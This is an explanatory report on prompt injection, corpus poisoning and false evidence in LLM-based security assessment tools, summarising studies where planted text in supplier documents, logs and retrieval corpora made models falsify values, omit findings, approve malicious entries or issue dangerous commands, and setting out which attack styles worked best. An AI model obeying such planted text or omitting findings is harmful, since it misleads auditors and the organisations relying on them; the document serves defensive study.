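# Prompt injection and corpus poisoning in LLM-based security assessment and compliance tools

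## How does an LLM-based assessment tool work, and who writes what it reads?

A security assessment checks how well an organisation protects its computer systems and data. Assessors work through a list of security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce a security risk, such as multi-factor login or tested backups. A published list of controls to assess against is called a control framework. Widely used frameworks include ISO/IEC 27002 (from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC), NIST SP 800-53 (from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the CIS Controls (from the non-profit Center for Internet Security). For each control, the assessor examines the evidence, meaning the documents, answers, logs and settings that describe what the organisation does, and records whether the control is in place, incomplete or missing. Practitioners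 call the whole process a gap analysis.

Much of this work is reading, and organisations have begun to hand it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM-based assessment tool is software in which a language model judges an organisation's security or its compliance with a control framework. The assessed party, which may be an organisation, supplier or department, normally provides much of the evidence. It also has a stake in the result, since a pass can win a contract, satisfy a regulator or spare the IT department a costly project. Much of what the model reads is therefore written by people who gain from a particular verdict. Some of them could add instructions that the model then follows (prompt injection), or plant misleading documents in the collection that the tool searches (corpus poisoning).

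### One control and its evidence

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 contains 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Control 8.11, a technological control, covers data masking, which means hiding or replacing sensitive values. For example, a support worker might see only the last four digits of a customer's card number.

An organisation that applies this control would normally have a written rule on which data to mask and from whom, and software settings that do the masking. An auditor can check the rule by reading the policy, but has to look at the support worker's screen or the database to find out whether the masking works. If the policy does not mention masking, the gap analysis records a non-conformity. An assessor who read only the policy would miss the gap if the policy contained the rule but the screen still showed full card numbers.

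### From policy document to verdict

In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of this kind step by step and test it on real policies. They built it for small and medium-sized organisations, which often cannot pay for specialised hardware or heavy use of commercial models and may not want to send internal policies to a cloud service. The tool runs openly downloadable models on an ordinary desktop processor.

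A full set of security policies is too long for such a model to process at once. ReCon therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The collection is called the retrieval corpus, and its searchable form is the retrieval index. The configuration that agreed best with human auditors processes a policy document in seven steps.

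1. The software extracts the paragraphs, cleans them, and packs them into chunks of 250 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so a chunk holds a little under 200 words. Each chunk repeats the last 50 tokens of the one before, which keeps a rule readable when it straddles a boundary.
2. An embedding model, a small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector: a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
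3. The vectors go into ChromaDB, a database designed for search by similarity. This is the retrieval index.
4. For a given control, say data masking, the software fetches the 15 chunks whose vectors lie closest to that of the control's text.
5. A second model, known as a reranker, takes the control and each of these chunks as a pair and scores how relevant the chunk is. The five best chunks stay in and the other ten drop out.
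6. The software assembles a prompt, the text that the LLM receives. It contains an instruction to act as an auditor, the criteria for the judgement, the wording of the requirement, the five chunks and the format of the answer.
7. The LLM returns a verdict of conformity or non-conformity, with a written justification.

The software then repeats this process for the remaining controls, producing 93 verdicts in total. The LLM never receives the whole policy. Its verdict on data masking rests on about 900 words from five places in the documents, plus whatever it learned in training. A similarity search returns the closest passages even when none is about the subject. If a policy doesn't mention masking, the model still gets five chunks, perhaps on access rights or encryption, and has to infer from them that the rule is absent.

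### How well the verdicts match those of auditors

Negi and colleagues obtained three real sets of policy documents from three independent certified auditors, along with each auditor's verdicts. One set satisfied 21 of the 93 controls, another 55, and the third all 93. They tested eight models with 12 search setups each, which produced 26,784 verdicts to compare with the auditors' verdicts.

The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with eight billion parameters, agreed with the auditors on 80.65% of controls. That figure needs a baseline. The auditors had passed 169 of the 279 controls across the three sets, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

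κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Granite's kappa was 0.528, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on satisfied and missing controls, was 75%. A program that always gives the same answer would get 50%. Four of the eight models scored below 60% on that measure, including Phi-4, the largest tested.

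Most of the auditors' verdicts were passes, and Granite's raw agreement was higher than its balanced accuracy. This suggests that it recognised satisfied controls more reliably than missing ones, so its mistakes tended to be false passes, which most assessed parties would welcome. All eight models are small and much weaker than the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so 80.65% is not the method's upper limit.

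Data masking was one of the controls that several models wrongly passed. The auditor had recorded a non-conformity because the policy did not mention masking. The prompt included the wording of the ISO requirement as a guide to what to look for, and many models treated that wording as part of the policy. Google's Gemma 3n's output stated that the policy mentioned data masking. Negi and colleagues blame the prompt design as well as the models, because the prompt put the requirement and the evidence side by side in one text. The models' stated confidence did not help identify such errors. It was 90 or 95 for a pass and 30 for a fail, whether or not the verdict was correct, and Gemma 3 gave a score of 65 to both a right answer and a wrong one.

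Even a better model would not show whether anyone carries out a policy. Negi and colleagues define conformity as documentary coverage, meaning that the policy includes what the standard requires. A pass on control 8.11 means that the documents contain adequate wording about masking, but the support worker may still see every card number in full.

*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026), a paper by German researchers, describes a different design, in which cooperating LLM agents work through parts of an audit under IT-Grundschutz, the security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The researchers are similarly modest about automation. They conclude that full automation "remains elusive" and see the auditor's job moving from collecting material by hand to checking what the system has drafted.

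### Where organisations use such tools

Besides checking policies for compliance, LLM-based tools assess suppliers, a task practitioners call third-party risk assessment. A company that gives a supplier access to its network or data sends the supplier a security questionnaire and asks for supporting documents. LLMs can sort the questions, read the replies and suggest a rating. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a model to sort questionnaire items by labelling each with the control it covers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), which draws on the CIS Controls, has models act as an analyst at a medium-sized company and rate each business partner's risk from 0 to 10.

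Supplier assessment shows why automation appeals. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), a survey of 1,465 IT and security practitioners published by the software vendor ProcessUnity, found that organisations had an average of 2,643 third parties and assessed only 36% of them. Of the respondents, 40% had a backlog, 19% had fully adopted AI for managing supplier risk, and another 25% had partly adopted it. Just over half (51%) said their assessments used suppliers' own documentation of their practices and policies.

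Internal auditors use LLMs more for planning and writing than for testing. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar. Sixty percent used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, 35% for risk assessment and audit planning, and 30% for audit testing. The IIA (2026), the professional association of internal auditors, reports higher numbers from 373 senior audit leaders in North America: 68% used AI in audit planning, 64% in risk assessment and 58% in fieldwork. About half of the use in planning, and more than half in risk assessment and fieldwork, was only occasional. AuditBoard, an audit software vendor, took part in the IIA survey. Both groups audit all kinds of business activity, so the figures aren't specific to cybersecurity. Gartner's 30% for audit testing is the closest of these figures to a measure of how many auditors use AI to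 judge whether controls are in place.

The US defence department is also piloting AI agents for parts of its "authority to operate" process, the security approval that new software needs, which can take two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon eyes AI agents to slash software approval times*. Officials want generative AI to produce the required documentation as well as perform compliance tasks. In *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*, Hochenberg (2026) credits the US Army's own AI tool with speeding up its move to "zero trust", a security approach that trusts no user or device automatically.

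The largest figures come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Their software produces more alerts than people can examine, and analysts must first sort real incidents from false alarms, a task known as triage. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) reviews research systems that use LLMs to analyse logs, explain alerts and extract information from threat reports. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used some form of AI or machine learning in their centre, a category wider than LLMs. Only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, and the rest used it individually, often with no agreed way of checking the output. A separate survey by the SANS Institute (2026), the security training organisation behind both surveys, found that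 27% of 536 practitioners described their use of AI as mature, and that 63% had seen significant shortcomings when they used it to detect and respond to threats.

### Prompt injection, corpus poisoning and false evidence

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the tool. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that someone else gives the model to read, such as a web page, an email or a supplier's policy, so the attacker does not need access to the tool.

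The weakness lies in how LLMs take in text. Developers join their own instructions to material from outside and send the model the result as a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is unsafe because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model firmly separates the developer's commands from the document under review.

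Older software had a comparable problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term, and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, because developers can mark a passage as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it.

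David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply. In a security assessment, the assessed party is in the candidate's position, and a control framework replaces the job requirements. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) shows that instructions inside source documents can alter the output of LLMs that prepare industrial compliance documents, a task closely related to security assessment. ReCon's trouble with data masking was a milder result of the same lack of boundaries between parts of a prompt. Several models treated text from one part as if it belonged to another, even though nobody was attacking the tool.

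In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants documents in the retrieval corpus so that the tool retrieves them for certain questions and the model relies on them. For this to work in the ReCon pipeline, the planted text has to be among the five chunks that reach the prompt. The text may contain an instruction, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection as well, or it may contain only wrong information in the style of an ordinary reference document.

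False evidence is an untrue statement offered as fact, with no instruction to the model. An example is a policy that says the company masks all card numbers when it does not. Human auditors have always had to deal with false evidence, and it can succeed without any weakness in the model. A tool that measures documentary coverage will pass the policy whether or not it is true, because it contains the wording that the standard requires. A defence that looks for commands in documents will not detect false evidence, because it contains no commands.

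Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the output changes as the attacker wanted. Each study defines that change in its own way, so equal percentages from two studies may describe quite different damage. Results also depend on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

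### Who can write to each input

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes questions for a risk review before an organisation deploys an LLM system, including what untrusted content can enter the prompt, the retrieved passages, the system's memory and the output of its tools. For a security assessment tool, that content includes at least six kinds of text, whose writers have different motives.

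| Input | Who can write to it | What a writer could gain | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed party's documents | Its staff, and consultants who draft its policies | A false pass on a missing control; for a team that wants a bigger budget, a false fail | One assessment, or as long as the documents stay in the retrieval index |
| Supplier answers and attestations | The supplier's staff | A false pass or a low risk score, and with it the contract | Until the next questionnaire, which may be a year or more away |
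| Logs | Anyone whose actions the systems record, including outsiders and intruders | A wrong priority: a real alert goes to the bottom of the pile | Usually until the log entry expires; longer if an analyst has closed the case |
| Public threat reports | Anyone who can publish online or contribute to a shared feed | A wrong priority, or an omitted control | As long as the report stays in the index, for every organisation that uses it |
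| The framework library (control texts and ready-made selections of controls) | The tool's vendor, its administrators, and contributors to shared repositories | An omitted control, or a weaker requirement that produces false passes | Every assessment until someone compares the library with the official text |
| The tool's own earlier outputs | The tool, and indirectly anyone who influenced an earlier finding | The same false pass or false fail again, with the look of a settled finding | As long as the tool reuses them, even after the original document has gone |

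The differences in duration follow from the design of RAG systems. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 countermeasures drawn from 43 publications. It links each attack to the part of the system where it enters, the weakness it uses and the harm it does. The paper identifies two trust boundaries. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the collection, where they stay. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt, where any text an attacker has planted can influence the answer directly.

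Sixteen of the catalogue's 38 attacks enter through the documents, and 14 of those are forms of poisoning. An instruction in a single uploaded file may affect only one answer, but a poisoned document remains until somebody detects or removes it, and can reappear whenever a search matches it. The catalogue is a limited guide to real danger because it counts kinds of attack in the research literature, where attack papers outnumber defence papers by 31 to 9, and Nouyep and colleagues have not yet tested it on systems in everyday use.

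They also sort RAG systems by whether documents can come from internal sources only, authenticated contributors, or open sources. They judge four of the poisoning risks less likely when all sources are internal. The open category includes untrusted suppliers as well as the public internet, which is a problem for supplier assessment because its purpose is to read what suppliers send. A company can require suppliers to log in before uploading documents, so that it knows who sent them, but those suppliers still want to pass the assessment.

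On 13 June 2026, an automated scan by the security company Snyk identified this route in a published "agent skill", a package of instructions that an AI agent loads to do a particular job. The skill analyses security questionnaires and reviews the evidence and attestations that suppliers send. Snyk's *vendor-cyber-risk-analyst* (2026), named after the skill, gives a medium-risk warning of indirect prompt injection because outsiders write text that enters the model's prompt. The warning concerns the skill's design. Snyk reports no attack on the skill and no test of whether one would succeed, and almost any tool that reads supplier questionnaires would trigger a similar warning.

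A false pass for a supplier can also remain uncorrected for a long time even if the index isn't poisoned. In the Ponemon Institute's survey, 27% of respondents received updates on a supplier's security only once a year, and 18% never received any.

Logs and threat reports differ from the other evidence in that their writers may have no relationship with the organisation. A log records what people do to a system, and some entries repeat text that an outsider sent, such as the user name in a failed login. Threat reports come from companies, government agencies and volunteers, partly through sharing platforms such as MISP, which thousands of organisations use, according to Habibzadeh and colleagues. Crowley found that 80% of security operations centres use threat intelligence. Half used it in managing vulnerabilities, where it can affect which weaknesses staff repair first. A misleading report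 can therefore do harm by shifting attention and money from one control to another, even without changing any compliance verdict.

Few outsiders can alter the framework library, but an error there affects the most assessments. *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) proposes an LLM adviser for organisations under Ukrainian cybersecurity rules. The adviser picks a base profile, a ready-made selection of controls, from a repository and then chooses specific controls to complete it. If a control were missing from the base profile, it might never be considered, and honest evidence from the assessed party would not restore it. Under the proposal, a group of experts reviews each draft, but they would have to notice that the control was missing.

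A tool may also read its own earlier outputs, which are easy to overlook because nobody submits them. Some tools keep a memory of past conversations, and others store finished reports in the same collection as the evidence. The tool can then read a mistaken pass from last year as supporting evidence under the organisation's own name. Nouyep and colleagues treat memory as a separate point of attack, found only in systems that have it.

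To treat these six inputs differently, a tool needs provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from and who could have changed it. Chunking makes that record easy to lose. A paragraph from a supplier's brochure and one from an auditor's signed report look much alike once the software has cut them out of their documents and placed them together in a prompt. The model can take the source into account only if the software keeps a source label on each chunk, and an investigator can trace a bad verdict to its source only if the software also logs the chunks it retrieved.

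## Can instructions hidden in the evidence change the verdict?

No published study appears to have tested hidden instructions on a working cybersecurity compliance product. Two laboratory studies from 2026 come closest. Watson and colleagues planted instructions in industrial paperwork, including suppliers' compliance data, and Pandey and Bhujang, in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted them in security logs. In both studies the instructions often changed what the model wrote, but success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, the kind of instruction and the task.

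### Instructions in compliance documents

Watson and colleagues, engineers at Purdue University, set up six tasks in which a model turns a source document into a formal record. In the task most like supplier assessment, the model extracts compliance data from a vendor's reply to a request for a quote and puts it into a fixed structure. The other tasks produce product descriptions for the EU's planned digital product passports, hazard summaries for chemicals, maintenance work orders, quality inspection reports and customs classifications.

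As in ReCon, the policy-checking tool described above, the model receives outside text in its prompt and returns a structured answer. But this system has no search step, and its model mostly reports what a document contains, while ReCon's model has to judge whether a control is adequately covered.

Real documents of this kind are often confidential, so the researchers used synthetic ones. Each of the five models under test wrote one document per task from a template, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The planted instructions had five aims:

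- Override: drop part of the task and do something else.
- Suppression: leave out information that belongs in the record.
- Falsification: replace a true value with a false one.
- Schema break: abandon the required format.
- Exfiltration: reveal information that the record should not contain.

The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The success rate varied most by model, from 89.7% for Qwen2.5, 85.5% for Llama 3.1 and 83.8% for Mistral to 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. It varied much less by task, from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for product descriptions and quality reports, with the supplier task at 62.8%. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on which models were tested, and would have been far lower with three strong models and two weak ones.

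Watson and colleagues placed each instruction either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The rate was 57.0% in the document and 73.2% at the end of the prompt. They suggest, but did not test, that models give more weight to text near the point where they start writing. A supplier can normally edit its own documents but not the customer's prompt, so 57.0% is the more relevant figure for supplier assessment.

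Falsification was the most successful aim on every task, at 74% for the supplier task and 97% for maintenance work orders. It worked every time on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet, where no other aim succeeded in more than 5%. Override was the least successful aim overall, at 47.7%. According to Watson and colleagues, this is because an instruction to override openly contradicts the developer's prompt, while an instruction to falsify reads like a correction. Models routinely receive genuine corrections and are supposed to act on them.

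Falsification in this experiment is still prompt injection, because the planted text tells the model to change something. False evidence is similar but needs no instruction. For example, in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) got deployed assistants to repeat a false security certification that was invisible to human readers of the file.

### How reliable the 65.1% is

A program searched the outputs for tell-tale text associated with each planted instruction. This method is inexpensive and consistent, but it can miscount. In one supplier trial, an instruction in the document told the model to change the quoted price to one cent. Claude Sonnet ignored it, used the real total of $11,040 and added a note about a suspected prompt injection. Because the note mentioned the one-cent price, a simple search for that figure would count this refusal as a successful attack. Claude's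 45% on falsification may include some refusals of this kind, but the details of the scoring are in the published code rather than the paper.

In another supplier trial, Claude Sonnet flagged a confidential passage as out of place and recommended a review, but it copied the confidential reference number into its warning, so a search for the number would correctly report a leak.

Suppression is harder to score because a model can leave something out without being told to. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), a paper on defending models against prompt injection, describes a simple check, which is to run every test item without an injection and see whether the measure still records a success. Watson and colleagues made 150 clean runs but did not check whether the outputs were correct or report how often the scoring program found a "success" in them. If a model tends to omit a defect from inspection reports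 anyway, some of the omissions attributed to the injection are ordinary errors.

The paper also lists "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" among its models but reports results for "Claude Sonnet 5", and its text does not explain the mismatch. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). The two are different models, and the 10.7% could be for either.

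The number of trials doesn't match the described design either. Six tasks, five documents per task, five models, two routes, five aims and three variants of each instruction would give

6 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 4,500 trials.

Two variants instead of three would give the reported 3,000. The percentages are consistent, since the rates for the five models and the rates for the two routes both average 65.1%. The error is therefore more likely to be in the description of the design, and the main result probably stands.

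### Instructions in security logs

Pandey, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, and Bhujang, of Arizona State University, studied log triage. This task is more distantly related to compliance assessment because the model evaluates events, not controls. But in both tasks, the model gives a verdict on text written partly by the people it is meant to catch.

The assumed attacker has no account on the system and does not know the tool's prompt. The attacker can only send traffic to a public server, whose logs record some of it. The model cannot run commands or change anything, so the attacker can only cause a wrong judgement.

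A program generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, using the fields and attack types of two public research datasets. It then added planted text to one field of every malicious entry. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. There were four kinds of planted text:

- a crude command to disregard earlier instructions
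- a false claim of authority, in which the text poses as a note from the security team
- an imitation of trusted output, in which the text looks like the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- a command dressed up as encoded data

Pandey and Bhujang tried each of the four kinds of text against four versions of the tool on three tasks, which made 48 conditions. The first version had no defence. The second put tags around each log field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third used the tags and a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the tags and limited the answer to a few fixed options, such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

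An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log showed otherwise. The commands disguised as encoded data failed in all 12 of their conditions. The table gives the success rates for the other three kinds.

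| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Crude command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | Claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitation of trusted output | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Crude command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | Claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitation of trusted output | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
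| Recommendation | Crude command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | Claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitation of trusted output | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each rate is based on 120 malicious entries and has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so small differences mean little. The experiment did not test the malicious entries without planted text. The encoded commands partly make up for this, because their 0% success rate on all three tasks suggests that gpt-4o-mini recognised these attacks well enough when the planted text did not mislead it.

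### Crude commands and claims of authority

Crude commands did not flip any labels. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the usual wording of such commands is a well-known target of safety training. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4o-mini was also the first model in OpenAI's API to use the "instruction hierarchy", a method that trains a model to put the developer's instructions above conflicting ones from less trusted text. The result is consistent with this training, but the experiment included no model without it for comparison.

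With no defence in place, false claims of authority hid 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%). According to Pandey and Bhujang, the model noticed the signs of an attack but gave the forged note more weight. A note saying that someone has already approved an entry reads more like information an analyst would want than like a command, because security teams do approve some unusual traffic in advance. Training a model to ignore every such note would therefore make it worse at triage.

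Watson and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Open overrides succeeded least often, and apparent corrections succeeded most often. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) also fits this pattern. It tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. GPT-4o resisted one blatant override in all five attempts but obeyed a planted instruction posing as official procedure in all five. Over 160 trials, it issued the planted command word for word 52.5% of the time. The rate was 86.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

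When Shah told the models only to investigate and report, the rate fell below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3, which still obeyed in 30% of trials. The low rates are less reassuring for assessment tools, whose only product is a report, because Shah counted the commands that the models issued and did not measure whether their written reports had become misleading.

An assessment tool could pass tests that use only crude commands and still accept any note presented as coming from the audit team. Pandey and Bhujang also advise against relying on such tests alone, because crude commands were among the easiest attacks for their model to reject.

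A model can also point out a planted instruction and still issue a dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the injection in 115 of Shah's 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but in 31 trials it issued a different dangerous one. It issued no dangerous commands in the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

*The Injection Paradox*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that a model overreacted to a planted instruction when recommending products. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked one brand among its top two choices in 54% of trials. After the researchers planted an instruction in one of the brand's four documents, the brand did not make the top two in any of 50 trials. The attack backfired, but it still changed the answer. An assessment tool that reacted the same way might fail controls that were in place. It would do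 better to report the planted instruction and judge the controls on the remaining evidence.

### Flipped labels and omitted findings

The highest attack success rate in the log study, 96%, was for summaries written by an undefended model after it read an imitation of trusted output. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, the model never labelled the malicious entry benign in those summaries. Instead, it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitoring program that looked for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. The count is slightly uncertain because the paper's only example of a successful attack of this kind says the entry "has been classified as benign".

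Pandey and Bhujang attribute the weakness to the number of choices a model makes when writing a summary. It has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can affect all of these decisions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a summary could fail in several ways and a label in only one. However, with no defence, claims of authority succeeded more often against labels (68%) than against summaries (49%).

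For a security assessment, the important difference between a flipped label and an omitted finding is that a reviewer can see the flipped label in the report. If a tool wrongly passes control 8.11, on data masking, its report says that masking conforms to the standard, and an auditor who doubts this can check the policy. But if a tool's summary of a supplier's 80-page security report doesn't mention backups, the reader cannot tell whether the backups were fine, whether the supplier's report ignored the subject, or whether the model dropped a page about failed recovery tests. Finding out means reading the supplier's report, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

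ReCon returns a verdict for each control on a fixed list of 93, so a missing verdict would stand out. Its written justifications are less constrained, and one can omit a contrary passage and still support a definite pass.

Watson and colleagues' suppression trials show that a prescribed format does not prevent omissions by itself. Their models had to fill in set structures, yet suppression succeeded in 78% of trials with quality inspection reports, compared with 27% with maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information may be more noticeable in some tasks than in others. A blank in a required field is easy to spot, but a list of four defects looks complete even if the inspector found five. Security findings usually come in lists like this, because nobody knows in advance how many problems an assessment will find.

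If a tool summarises long documents and then judges the controls from its summaries, a finding left out of the summaries cannot affect any verdict. The verdicts may then be wrong even though they follow correctly from the summaries, and a reviewer who only checks the verdicts against the summaries will find no error.

### What the simple defences achieved

In the log study, the average success rate across all tasks and all kinds of planted text was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with tags and the filter, and 11.8% with tags and fixed answers. These averages include the encoded commands, which never worked, and the crude commands, which rarely did. For claims of authority and imitations of trusted output alone, the rates work out at 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5% respectively. Both combinations of defences still cut the rate by more than half, but nearly a quarter of these attempts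 succeeded against tags and fixed answers, which had the lowest overall average.

No version was best in every test. Tags reduced the success rate of authority claims against labels from 68% to 15%, but imitations of trusted output still succeeded against summaries 75% of the time. The filter cut that rate to 27%. With the filter, however, the success rate of crude commands against summaries rose from 5% to 15%, and the paper does not explain why.

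Authority claims flipped 33% of labels when the tool had to choose from fixed answers, compared with 15% when it used tags and left the answer free. Pandey and Bhujang explain that limiting the answer does not stop the model from reading the forged note. It also removes room for hedging, so a model inclined to defer to the note has to turn its doubt into a definite label. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, it also applies to the many compliance tools, including ReCon, that must answer "conforms" or "does not conform".

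None of the 48 conditions included an adaptive attacker. Pandey and Bhujang present the four versions as baselines for comparison. Among other measures, they recommend that a tool track which field each piece of text came from, and that the model cite the fields behind any verdict of harmless. A forged note might still appear among the citations, but a human reviewer would see what the verdict depended on.

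*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from combined defences. Across three commercial-grade models, planted instructions succeeded in 83.4% of attempts on average. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, which left 8.4%. The initial 83.4% is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's starting rate, even though both studies planted text in log fields.

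### How far the rates apply to current tools

Most of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini date from 2024, and OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The three small open models in Watson and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024. Small models still matter because tools such as ReCon run on them, but the 89.7% rate for Qwen2.5 is poor evidence about a tool that runs on a leading model of late 2026. The 10.7% rate for Claude Sonnet, the newest model in that study, is a better starting point, though by the paper's count it still failed nearly half of the falsification trials.

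Pandey and Bhujang showed how quickly such figures go out of date. Alongside the real model, they ran a simple simulator built to match the published research on prompt injection. The simulator predicted that crude commands would flip 92% of labels with no defence, but they flipped none in the real model. Across the 48 conditions, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. Predictions of a 2026 model's behaviour based on Pandey and Bhujang's figures could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

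The tool's design also affects how often attacks succeed. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a log summariser that uses retrieval-augmented generation. Its five models included Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 in the sizes that Watson and colleagues used. The attack succeeded if the summary passed on a contact address supplied by the attacker, which happened in 16.1% of 2,250 runs. Qwen2.5 averaged 26.4%, Mistral 26.0% and Llama 3.1 13.8%, whereas all three were above 80% in the compliance study.

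In two of the nine conditions, the attack failed because the search step never retrieved the planted entry, so the models never saw the instruction. When the tool searched only ten log entries, one of which contained a planted instruction, the average rate was 60.4%. A compliance tool that reads five passages from a policy is perhaps closer to the ten-entry case than to one that searches a hundred, but nobody has measured this.

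Real systems also alter text before a model reads it, by cutting off long log fields, converting formats and adding labels. Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that these changes could help or hinder an attack, but their synthetic logs did not go through them. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes tracing planted text through a working company's log system to the AI agents at the other end. It is a poster from the software company Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, and its abstract gives no success rates. Compliance documents change in similar ways when software extracts the text from a PDF and splits it into chunks, but Watson and colleagues gave their models plain text files.

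## What can a few planted documents in the retrieval corpus do?

In most of the experiments above, the model was certain to read the attacker's text, because the researchers put it in the document or log entry under review. A tool that searches a corpus reads only a few passages for each question, so a planted document has no effect unless the search finds it. Most measurements of how often planted documents work come from general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote a song or when a phone went on sale. These questions are less like security assessment than the supplier documents in Watson and colleagues' study are, though the search systems resemble ReCon's. Nobody appears to have published a test on a corpus of compliance documents.

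### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) described the attack that most later work builds on. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus, but cannot read the corpus or query the language model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker has no access to the search model either. All the PoisonedRAG figures below refer to this version.

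Call the question Q, the attacker's answer R and the planted text P. The search returns the k passages that lie closest to Q, and E(Q) stands for that set. The planted text has to meet two conditions:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q). The planted text is among the k passages that reach the model.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q, P) = R. The model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it reads.

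A text can meet both conditions and still fail, because the real prompt also contains other passages, some of which may support the correct answer.

Zou and colleagues tested whether planted texts must both be retrieved and steer the model toward a false answer. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real web searches with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 answered each question from five retrieved passages. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the texts met both conditions, 3% when they were always retrieved but did not support the false answer, and 2% when they were written to steer the model but were never retrieved.

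The researchers also planted false statements without adapting them to the search. These succeeded on 69% of the Natural Questions items and on all 100 items from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. A search by meaning tends to find any text on the right subject, so a false document can distort answers even if its writer knows nothing about retrieval.

### Share of the corpus and share of the prompt

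Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question. As a share of the Natural Questions corpus, that is

5 / 2,681,468 ≈ 0.0000019, or about 0.0002%.

The model received only five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of them (96%) were planted. Planted texts can therefore make up nearly everything the model receives on one subject, even when they are a negligible part of the collection.

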